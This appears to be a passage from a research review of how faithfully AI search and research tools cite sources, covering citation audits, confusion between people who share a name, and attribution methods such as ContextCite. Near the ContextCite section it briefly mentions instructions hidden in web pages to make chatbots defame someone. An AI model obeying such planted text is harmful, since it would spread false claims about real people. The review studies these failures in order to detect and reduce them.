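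The researchers suspect that the companies' search engines are responsible. This is plausible for suitability, because a model can cite only what its search returns, but the case is weaker for fidelity. Perplexity's reasoning model had about half the fidelity failures of its ordinary one (18.0% against 34.1%), although the two share a search system and their rates of unsuitable sources differed by only 1.5 points. xAI's reasoning model did almost no better than its ordinary one. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of search from the effect of writing.

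It also gives two figures for the share of users who meet at least one misleading citation, up to 96% in the abstract and up to 90% in the introduction. The detailed results support the higher figure, but as a share of responses, because the study had no users. At least one citation failed on at least one measure in 96.1% of responses from a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and in 71.3% from Claude Haiku, which had the lowest rate. These rates depend heavily on the number of citations per response. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed on fidelity, but because it averaged nearly 13 citations per response, 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such failure.

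The missing pages also mean that the rates could be too high or too low. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because forums and blogs often block automated visitors, and 67.9% of forum pages failed to download. These pages probably do include some unsuitable sources. But the software also failed on PDF files. The researchers note that these are mostly research and official documents, whose absence makes the remaining sources look worse than the full set.

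### Google's AI Overviews

Oumi, an AI start-up, audited Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It ran the same 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was answering the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The newspaper's report, published in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, says that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but that the share of correct answers whose links did not completely support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

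*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, shows that this comparison uses a much smaller sample, the 158 searches that produced usable overviews and citations in both rounds. The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 overviews, including the incorrect ones. Among correct overviews alone, the shares are about 42% and 60%. With so few searches, the increase has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so support probably did get worse, but it is hard to say by how much. The February level is better established because Oumi could assess 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews. Of these, 91% were correct, and 57% of the correct ones contained at least one unsupported claim.

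The audit was also stricter than the newspaper's wording suggests. Many links in an overview point to a particular fragment of a page. Oumi kept only overviews in which every link did this, and treated the fragments, with the page's title and address, as the material Gemini had worked from. A claim could therefore count as unsupported when the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the same page, where a reader who opened the link would find it. A single unsupported detail also failed an overview, even if its answer to the question was correct and well supported. Of the individual claims, 67% had support.

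Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". It objected that the questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test with some wrong answers in its key, and that they do not resemble what people search for. Errors in the key could affect the accuracy figures but not the support figures, which come from comparing an overview with its own sources. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers.

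The objection that SimpleQA doesn't resemble ordinary searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that SimpleQA keeps only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in preliminary tests, and that OpenAI designed it for models without internet access. Accuracy may well be higher on ordinary searches. It may also be lower in some areas, because every SimpleQA question has a settled answer, while many questions about private people have no answer online.

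Oumi has a commercial interest in the result. It built HallOumi++, the detector used to judge support, and its post advertises a platform it sells for building similar models. HallOumi++ was not public at the time, so outsiders could not repeat the audit. Webb reports that a manual check of 25 accurate overviews found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This is somewhat reassuring, but 25 overviews contain only about 75 claims.

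Some of the questions were about named people, and the newspaper's examples include one false answer that a cited page contradicted and another that a cited page partly supported. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it gave 1987, a year too late. One of its links was a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987, so a judge model checking that page for 1987 would have found it.

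Any audit of support would also pass a citation to a hoax, provided the hoax supports the claim. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post in which he claimed to have won a made-up hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google named him as the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited the championship.

### Research agents

A research agent is a model that runs many searches by itself and then writes a long report. In Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, researchers at the accounting and consulting firm PwC tested 14 models in this role. They checked each citation in three ways:

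- **Link:** does the address open?
- **Relevance:** is the page about the same topic as the claim?
- **Factual support:** does the page support the specific facts, numbers and dates?

For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. Factual support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% of its citations passed the factual check. A hurried reader who opened a cited page would notice whether it was relevant, but relevance is a particularly poor guide to factual support when the claim is about a person. A newspaper profile of Reyl, for example, is relevant to almost any claim about her, including claims it doesn't support.

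The researchers also tested two of the models with different search limits. When the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and were still relevant. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with more pages to read mixes up which fact came from which page.

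That may be right, but their method could itself cause some of the fall. When a paragraph has a single link at the end, their software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the link was meant to cover only the last sentence, the software would count the earlier claims as misattributed when they are actually unsourced. If more searching leads to longer paragraphs with fewer links per sentence, the score drops even if the model matches claims to sources just as well.

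Validation of the judge is also thin, with a manual review of 50 to 100 verdicts. The paper describes 130 queries, but some of its success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 queries and possible with 30. Some of the comparisons may therefore use fewer queries than the headline number suggests.

### Documents supplied in advance

Search adds a lot of noise to these audits, since pages disappear and different models find different pages. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes this noise by giving every model the same documents. It contains 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files, which average about 41 pages. A model has to answer each question and draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that contains the evidence. To identify the essential evidence, the researchers hid one element at a time and noted when a strong model failed without it.

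CiteVQA's main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy, gives credit only when both the answer and the evidence are good enough. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 76.0 out of 100. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for its answers, 87.1, but scored only 59.0 on the strict measure, where no open model exceeded 22.5. CiteVQA also reports a "recall", the share of essential regions that the model's boxes matched, which differs from citation recall. Imprecisely drawn boxes caused at most 5% of the failures, while boxes on the wrong page or the wrong element caused between 35% and 52%.

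These failures are weaker evidence than they appear that models often do not know where their answers come from, because roughly half of them came from the format of the test. In a follow-up, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) gave six open models 719 of the questions and let them quote their evidence instead of giving coordinates. Separate software then located each quotation on the page. Between 82% and 97% of correct answers lacked proper evidence with coordinates, compared with 39% to 65% with quotations. The failure rate was still high, but the models had often found the right passage and could not express its position as numbers.

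AI tools can now copy text from a supplied document almost reliably. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume and asked for a supporting quotation from each article. Every quotation from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code appeared word for word in the right article, as did 94 of the 101 from Google's NotebookLM.

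The same tools were poor at judging how the articles used the term, classifying between 40% and 79% of passing mentions as substantial discussions. A similar mistake about a person could be serious. If an article on dental fraud quotes Reyl as an outside expert, a tool might copy her words perfectly and still describe the article as being about her.

### Why the rates differ, and what they cover

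Al Kalbani and colleagues also summarise SourceCheckup, an automated audit of medical answers that Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Across seven models, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. This is close to the 30.6% in *Verified Misguidance*, but the two studies counted different things, so the match is partly luck.

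| Audit | What one failure means | Failure rate | Questions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verified Misguidance* | A page lacks the claim or supports it only tangentially | 30.6% of citations | Not counted separately |
| Webb | A claim goes beyond the cited fragments | 33% of claims | Yes, some |
| Onweller and colleagues | A page does not support the specific facts | 23–61% of citations, commercial models | Not counted separately |
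| Ma and colleagues | The answer or the marked evidence is wrong | 24% of questions for the best model | Not counted separately |
| SourceCheckup | The sources do not support the statement | About 30% of statements, GPT-4o with search | No, medical questions |

Whether an audit counts claims or answers makes the largest difference to the rate it reports. In Oumi's data, a third of claims lacked support, but more than half of the correct overviews had at least one such claim, because an overview averages about three claims. Headlines tend to use the rate per answer, which is higher and rises as answers get longer. Someone worried about one sentence in an answer needs the rate per claim.

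Audits also differ in what they leave out. *Verified Misguidance* scored only sentences with citations, so its main result resembles citation precision, and a model could improve its score by citing less. An uncited accusation, like the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, would never enter the data. SourceCheckup and Oumi counted claims across whole answers, which is closer to recall. The amount of source text the judge receives also varies. Oumi's detector received fragments, *Verified Misguidance* allowed up to 50,000 characters of each page, and Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters for the relevance check. A disciplinary record near the bottom of a long biography could fall outside the shorter limits.

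The results also depend on the choice of questions, and these audits provide little evidence about people. SimpleQA is the only one of these test sets whose published examples include questions about named individuals, all of them famous. Stack Exchange has communities on politics and law, where some questions presumably involve public figures, but CITETRACE left out the sites on films and history, where people come up more often. None of the audits reports a separate rate for claims about people, let alone for private individuals.

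A reasonable guess is that links attached to claims about people fail about as often as other links, roughly one time in three. The true rate may be lower for well-known people, since search engines find plenty of pages about them. For someone like Reyl it could be much higher, and the measured rate would not include namesake errors. Detecting those errors requires a test in which the researchers know in advance which person each page describes, as they do in some tests of people search.

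## Tests of retrieval: the right page about the right person

Suppose that two dentists called Ana Reyl practise in the same state. The one on the coast qualified in 2004, opened a practice in 2011 and teaches at the state university. The other works inland, and the state dental board suspended her in 2019. A patient of the coastal dentist asks a chatbot about "Ana Reyl". The search returns pages about both women, and the chatbot writes four sentences:

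| Sentence | Cited page | Whom the page describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Reyl qualified in 2004. | State licence register | The coastal dentist |
| She opened her own practice in 2011. | The practice's website | The coastal dentist |
| The state dental board suspended her in 2019. | The board's order | The inland dentist |
| She teaches at the state university. | University staff page | The coastal dentist |

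An auditor who compares each sentence with its cited page finds that all four pages are real and support their sentences. Citation recall and citation precision are both 100%, but the biography doesn't match any real person. The error lies in the word "her", which attributes the board's order to the woman in the earlier sentences when it concerned another Ana Reyl. Checking each sentence separately misses this error because the state dental board did suspend someone named Ana Reyl in 2019.

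### Early measurements

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, described this flaw and proposed a measure that catches it, D-FActScore. It adapts FActScore, which breaks a biography into single facts and reports the share that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports. D-FActScore has four steps, of which the second and third are new:

1. Split the text into single facts.
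2. Group the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. For each group, find the real person whose page supports the most facts in it.
4. Count a fact as supported only if that person's page supports it, and divide by the number of all facts.

A reader would assume all four facts about Reyl describe one woman. The coastal dentist fits best, and her pages support three of them, so D-FActScore is 75% while FActScore is 100%. If the chatbot had written that the board suspended "another dentist of the same name", the facts would form two groups and D-FActScore would be 100%.

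D-FActScore compares a biography with whichever person best fits the text, even if the user asked about someone else. A biography drawn entirely from the inland dentist's record would score 100% even though the patient meant the coastal one. The measure therefore detects a biography that mixes facts about two people, but not one that describes the wrong person. The second error is more likely when a search returns pages about only one of the two.

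Chiang and Lee took 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave each model five short passages per name and asked for a biography with citations. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, scored 94.8% on FActScore and 78.4% on D-FActScore. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, scored 98.3% and 92.1%. One biography that combined three men called John Hemming scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

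These models are long obsolete. The test was also easier than the open web in one respect, since Wikipedia titles often carry a label such as "(swimmer)". The cited passages fully supported only 55–73% of the models' sentences, so Chiang and Lee concede that they did not observe mixed biographies with high citation recall. Their argument that such biographies are possible rests on the logic of the measure, which is sound.

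When the passages covered several people and the model wrote about one, it chose the most famous, measured by Wikipedia page views, in only 45–55% of cases, roughly what chance would give with two or three candidates. The bias towards celebrities that Wang and Song found in texts with few details may be weaker when the model is given pages about each person.

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) is a larger test, with 36,098 questions about people, places and other things that share a name. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. The documents described Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. A small Llama model merged them into one senator who served in 1929 and 1930 "and again" from 1829. GPT-4 named both men with the right dates, but it answered only about 38% of the test's questions this completely, or 58% after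 seeing two worked examples.

Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the worst kind. They are more lenient towards an answer that is right about one person but does not say which, because it may serve the user well if one person with that name is much better known than the others. This leniency seems misplaced for a disciplinary record, since a patient will assume the answer is about the dentist they had in mind.

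A successor, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), added false and irrelevant documents to the same kind of question, which makes the task much more realistic. If two pages disagree about Ana Reyl, one may be wrong, and the model should discard it. The pages may also describe two different people named Ana Reyl, in which case the model should keep both pages and separate them.

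### Do search agents notice?

Current models can search repeatedly and ask the user questions. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 planted ambiguities. In 176 cases, several people or things fitted the same description. An agent could search, answer, or ask a simulated user for a clue.

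The questions contained 2.2 ambiguities on average, but no model asked for clarification more than 0.84 times per question unprompted. The most accurate model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43.1% correctly. A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%. When the models did ask, they usually asked about the right thing, so much of the difficulty is in noticing the need to ask. Tao and colleagues found that agents that kept searching instead of asking often did worse than agents that guessed. The questions cover films, games and finance as well as people, and there is no separate score for personal names.

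What an agent notices depends heavily on what its search tool displays. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents tasks such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations carried that name. A careful agent would ask which one. The table gives the share of runs in which agents went ahead anyway:

| What the search showed | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
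|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are very good at following up a sign that a second person exists, but without one they do no better than older models. Zhao and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable. If nothing an agent can look up differs between a world with one matching record and a world with two, then before it asks anything it must act equally often in both. Their tests used small databases, but the argument also applies to the web. If a search engine returns ten pages about the inland dentist, the model has no reason to suspect that there is another.

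Errors can also build on each other when an agent assembles a profile page by page, because it has to decide each time whether a new page belongs with the ones it has. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, studied this decision with records of French companies, which can be matched correctly by their official registration numbers. They showed a model between one and sixteen correct records of a company, then a record of a different company with a similar name. With sixteen records instead of one, six open models wrongly accepted the other company's record 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points more often, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 24 points more often.

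The models also accepted more of the records that did belong. Longer profiles mostly made them less strict rather than better at telling companies apart. One mistake then made others more likely. When Han and colleagues swapped one of four correct records for an intruder's, Qwen2.5-32B accepted the intruder's other records 55% of the time, up from 31%. If the same is true of people's records, then once the board's order is in the coastal dentist's profile, a news story about the same suspension will look like a good fit. In Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with its full address was enough to identify a company, longer profiles did not make the models less strict, but one wrong record still made the open models accept more records from the same intruder.

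Agents that write biographies of politicians do well by comparison. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) tested them on 400 American legislators and cabinet members from other countries. When the best system, Grok 4 Fast, started from the politician's Wikipedia page, 89% of the career events it listed for Americans were correct, and it found 70% of the events in the answer key. For the other politicians, the figures were 87% and 62%. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, which fixes each politician's identity before searching, also reports that about 90% of its facts are correct.

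Neither paper gives a separate rate for namesake errors, and Zhu's answer key could hide some. A judge model adds an event to the key if the agent's saved passages support it, so events from a namesake's career could enter the key and count as correct if a real page documents them. The suspension in Reyl's biography passed in the same way. The biography framework does screen its key for confused identities.

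An agent can also pick the wrong person when the two people have different names. *SearchAuditor* (2026) reproduces a run in which the model Kimi K2.6 had to find someone's surname from three biographical clues. It relied on a search-result snippet, decided that the results "clearly point to" a man called Ajak, and gave his name instead of the correct answer, Chikwe.

### Products that search for people

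Recruiters and sales teams use products that do the reverse, taking a description and returning a list of names. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) compared four of them on 119 queries in four languages. A typical query is for senior machine-learning engineers at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area. A language model splits the query into criteria, in this case job, employer and location. For each person a product returns, a second step searches the live web and marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. On a sample of 200 results, these marks agreed closely with human annotators' (a kappa of 0.84).

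| Product | Overall score out of 100 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Lessie | 65.2 | 8.2% |
| Exa | 55.0 | 18.4% |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 16.8% |
| Juicebox | 45.8 | 24.6% |

The overall score averages how well the people match the query, how many suitable people the product finds, and how complete their profiles are. The company behind Lessie, the top-scoring product, co-wrote the paper. The profile score rewards explanations of why each person matches, which the paper acknowledges may favour some designs, but Lessie's lead over Exa grows when that score is left out. Any bias from the choice of queries is harder to rule out. The paper's dates also contain an error, because it places its tests in January 2025 but names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did not exist then.

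*PeopleSearchBench*'s main weakness in testing identity is that it checks each criterion with a separate web search. If the product returns somebody with a common name, a page about one person with that name could confirm the employer and a page about another could confirm the location. FActScore can miss the same kind of error. *PeopleSearchBench* also counts a person as "qualified" after meeting only half the criteria. None of its four error types covers confusion between people who share a name, so it is better evidence about whether products find suitable candidates than about whether they confuse them.

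### Who gets named, and in which city

In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) gave four models with web search 120 prompts that a customer might write, such as a request for the best estate agent in Warsaw. He ran each prompt five times on each model on 24 July 2026. The prompts covered estate agents, car sales staff and insurance brokers in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia. Of the 2,400 responses, 25.8% named an individual. Grok 4.5 did so in 38.0% of its responses and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%. These figures are lower bounds because the detection software found only about 62% of the names in a comparison set.

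The study measures which people AI models name, not whether the models' statements about them are true. Żatuchin also runs Rankfor.AI, a firm that sells measurements of how often AI models mention its clients, although he reports several results that do not help the firm sell its service.

Its most useful finding here is that 7.6% of all responses cited at least one local business in an American town with the same name as the European city, such as a car dealership in Warsaw, Indiana. For Ireland, 23 of the 119 responses that first appeared to name an individual pointed to American people or businesses. An ordinary support check would pass such a citation if the dealership's page named the salesperson in the response, because the page is real and the city name matches.

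In 140 of its 600 responses, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the problem by asking which Dublin, Warsaw or Amsterdam the user meant. It never did so for Vilnius or Tallinn, which have no American namesake. The study reports that 177 responses, or 7.4% of the total, cited nothing, but its totals imply that 136 of these were clarifying questions, which had nothing to cite. Among responses that attempted an answer, only about 2% lacked a citation.

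Firms named after people cause further confusion. In Ireland, almost half of the apparent personal names turned out to be businesses. A complaint about an estate agency called John Murphy could be mistaken for a complaint about a man of that name, who may have retired years ago.

### Identity checks and their costs

A persistent identifier, such as a dentist's licence number, separates namesakes almost perfectly when both the question and the page include it, but often they don't. Even among companies, which have official numbers, only 74% of the winning suppliers in the French data and about a third of the Czech and Bulgarian entries had a valid one. Most people have no public number. Żatuchin compiled a list of 939 professionals to identify people by their LinkedIn addresses, but it matched under 7% of the mentions of individuals that his software detected. It matched none in Poland, where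 the models named somebody in 31% of responses.

Asking the user takes less work and covers more people. *mimeo* (2026), a program that compiles the published work of well-known experts, runs one web search and one model call to decide whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks a person, or the program stops if no user is present. This works only if the search reveals the second person and the user can tell the two apart. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) separates a name collision, which the context may resolve, from true ambiguity, which only the user can resolve. Asking about a name collision wastes time. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol asked which city was meant in 66 of 105 Irish calls, though most people looking for a Dublin estate agent probably mean the capital of Ireland.

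The wording of the question matters too, because asking "Do you mean the Ana Reyl who was suspended in 2019?" spreads the accusation to somebody who may never have heard it. Asking "Do you mean the dentist on the coast or the one inland?" distinguishes the two people without mentioning the accusation.

A third approach is to accept a page only if it matches the person on two attributes besides the name. Suppose that 20 people are called Ana Reyl and their birth years are spread evenly over 60 years. The chance that at least one of the other 19 shares a given Reyl's birth year is 1 − (59/60)^19, or about 27%. If the 20 people are also spread evenly over 50 districts, the chance that another Reyl matches on both birth year and district is below 1%.

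Real names are not spread evenly, because relatives share names and live near each other. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Also checking the street name brought the task completion rate back to nearly what it was with only one matching customer. But this check relies on customers knowing their own street, and a patient asking about Reyl may know only that Reyl is a dentist in town.

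Strict matching also discards pages about the right person. A newspaper report about "Ana Reyl, a dentist" with no age or town would fail a two-attribute rule, and a patient might then miss a real suspension. In the company data, Qwen2.5-32B identified 88% of the records that belonged to a company when it had sixteen records to compare against. When Han and colleagues made it strict enough to keep false matches at the level it had with one record, that fell to 11%. They had deliberately chosen companies that are easy to confuse, so the loss would usually be smaller.

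The people in the index and those who ask both lose some privacy. A system has to collect birth dates and streets to match on them, and anyone can then use it to find where Reyl lives. Żatuchin stored only a name, a job headline, a region and a profile address for each person, but his list was still personal data under the GDPR. He had to justify it in writing and set a date for deleting it.

Searches also expose the people who type them. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) tested the European Commission's proposed anonymisation of Google search data by trying to identify people from the queries. Some users had typed their own full names, one of them while asking whether he had anxiety. Another query contained a rare first name and an unusual surname, for which the researchers found a single match, a company manager. A chatbot that asks for a birth year and a street before it answers would make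 such queries easier to trace.

A licence number avoids much of this if the dental board already publishes it, since it doesn't reveal where Reyl lives. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, had no public profile. If a system would need the birth date of someone like him to tell him from a namesake, declining to answer is probably better.

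## Experiments: did the cited source produce the claim?

A model may recall from its training data that the state dental board suspended Ana Reyl in 2019, then cite the board's order because the order matches. Checking whether the order supports the claim can't distinguish this from a case where the model got the year from the order.

Abbas and colleagues changed facts in the documents to establish which claims came from a model's memory, then tested whether an entailment model, the kind of classifier some audits use to judge support, could identify those claims. It averaged 0.51 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

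This result is weaker evidence against relying on support than it looks. The edited passages contradicted the claims the models made from memory, so a competent support check should have marked those claims as unsupported. For one model, none of the values in its 35 claims from memory appeared in the cited passages, yet the classifier rated those claims as better supported than the ones that did come from the passages. The experiment mostly shows that such classifiers overlook altered numbers, and the argument against relying on support is a logical one that doesn't depend on it.

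### Removing or changing the source

The simplest experiment takes the page away and runs the model again. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses the result as a score:

score = Pr(claim | page present) − Pr(claim | page removed)

If the model gives the sentence about Reyl's suspension a probability of 95% with the board's order in its prompt and 5% without it, the score is 0.90, and the order clearly mattered. A low score is harder to interpret. Removing the order may change little because a newspaper report in the prompt gives the same year, or because the model learned the year in training and can produce it without the order, even if it used the order when it was in the prompt.

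Knowledge in a model's weights causes a lot of trouble for these experiments in practice. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce with no documents at all. A removal test would tend to suggest that these came from memory. But when the researchers changed the value in the passages, the model followed them in 191 of the 220 cases, so it was using the passages even for most claims it could produce without them.

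Changing the source is therefore the better test, because the source and the model's memory then support different answers. The researchers replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages. When asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B named Jerry Reed and dated the film to 1977, citing three passages, although the edited text gave 1952. When asked when Apple made the first iPhone, it answered 1967, as the edited passages did, so its citation was faithful even though the date was wrong.

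The result depends on details of the edit. The researchers first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so the original date could still appear in a heading. When they changed the titles too and dropped questions that contained the answer, the share of claims from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rate was 4.6% when a date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so the 4.6% figure is probably closer to what happens with ordinary pages.

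Larger models may also detect the manipulation. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date but added the one it had learned in training and disputed the source. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the model gave that year and warned that the information might be wrong. The researchers counted these answers as following the page. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

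The method also covers only numbers. In the Snowman example, it shows where the model got 1977, but not where it got Jerry Reed's name. An accusation such as "she stole from patients" contains no number to change, and nobody has measured how often models take claims like that from memory while citing a page.

### Planting the words in another document

Wallat and colleagues left the cited page alone and planted its words somewhere else. They tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries that Wikipedia can answer, and the model received five short Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

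1. The model answers with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it writes "Carl Weathers" and cites two passages.
2. The researchers copy the cited phrase to the end of another document, such as an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites that document for the same phrase.

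In this example it did, adding the Nixon article to the two original citations. The rate depended heavily on which document received the phrase:

| Document that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Answers that cited the altered document for it |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| One the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

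The 57% has become the best-known number in this field, usually quoted as the share of citations that are unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* applies it to current systems in general, and Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, credit it to a different paper. The experiment supports a much narrower claim, because it measured how often one model cited unfaithfully in a test designed to induce this, not how often its ordinary citations were unfaithful. The 57% also excludes answers that did not repeat the phrase. With those answers included, the rate is 39% of all 702 attempts with relevant but uncited documents.

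Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and found much lower rates. When they planted four words in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of claims on NaturalQuestions, and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three other sets of questions. Different instructions may explain much of the gap. Command-R+ cited about three documents per statement, so it could add the altered one and keep the rest, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had to give exactly one citation per sentence and could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original.

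Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same prompt without the planted words as a control. This was essential for interpreting the results for passages that an answer already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage in the new answer counts, the rate without the planted words is 100%, because the researchers had selected those passages for being cited. With the planted words, the rates are 79–90%, which would look like widespread unfaithfulness without this comparison.

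Both experiments share an ambiguity, which Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. Once the altered document contains the words, a model told to answer only from its documents may cite that document because it is following that instruction. This explanation is hard to accept for the Nixon article, where "Carl Weathers" appears at the end of an unfinished sentence from a speech. But nobody has checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often the explanation applies.

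### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a removal test that copes better with duplicate sources. It removes many random combinations of passages rather than one passage at a time:

1. Keep the model's answer fixed, and divide the documents into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Pick a random set of sources to keep, and compute the probability that the model would give the same answer from those alone.
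3. Convert the probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds have no such limits and therefore suit a linear model better.
4. Repeat this several dozen times, then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.
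5. Read each source's weight as its contribution to the answer.

In one published example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Suppose the answer is "The state dental board suspended Ana Reyl in 2019" and the model had three passages: the board's order, a newspaper report of the suspension, and the practice's website, which does not mention it. Removing the website never changes anything, so the table needs only the other two. The numbers are invented.

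| Passages kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the order nor the report | 1.8% | −4 |
| The report only | 73.1% | 1 |
| The order only | 88.1% | 2 |
| Both | 95.3% | 3 |

If every combination comes up equally often and we ignore LASSO's penalty, a passage's weight is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. This is (2 + 3)/2 − (−4 + 1)/2 = 4 for the order, (1 + 3)/2 − (−4 + 2)/2 = 3 for the report, and 0 for the website. Removing one passage at a time would have missed most of the effect of the order and the report. The probability is still 73% without the order and 88% without the report, so neither seems essential.

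Now suppose Reyl is famous and the model's training data covered the suspension. The log-odds might be 2 with neither passage and 3 with either or both. The order and the report then get a weight of only 0.5 each, even if the model took the year from the order. More removals would not help. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.507 at distinguishing claims based on memory from claims based on the passages, which is no better than chance.

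The original evaluation scored the method on how well it predicted the effects of further removals, so it could not have revealed this weakness. The method did well by that standard on two small models, and with only 32 removals it matched or beat simpler methods. The weakness should matter less for private people, because a model has usually learned little about them, but nobody has tested this.

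ContextCite has a clear advantage when a model has misread something, because it identifies the passage that led to the error. Searching for a page that supports the false claim may turn up nothing. James Keene alleges that Google's overviews attributed a life sentence to him that the linked Wikipedia page did not mention. A method like this might have shown which passage the claim came from. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, which would be useful if someone hid instructions in a web page to make chatbots defame a person. But it needs the model's probabilities, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not fully disclose, so an outsider like Keene could not run it.

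The main drawback is that every new answer needs its own set of removals. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this computation with a successor called AT2. It uses attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how strongly each earlier word affects the next one. Some heads indicate the source of an answer much better than others, so AT2 runs removals on a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each head. It then scores new answers from their attention weights alone. AT2 performed about as well as repeated removals with a fraction of the computation, and it can also trace an answer to the model's own intermediate reasoning. Because it learns from removals, it probably has the same difficulty with facts the model learned in training.

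### Inside one model

van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to cite. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with short factual questions from a collection called PopQA. For each question they ran the model twice, once with a sentence that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar but irrelevant sentence. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it used it.

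Their technique, activation patching, copies internal values from one run into the other. After the word "Kampala", the model can open a square bracket, which starts a citation, or end the sentence with a full stop. If copying one component's values from the first run into the second makes the bracket more likely, that component helps determine whether the model cites a source.

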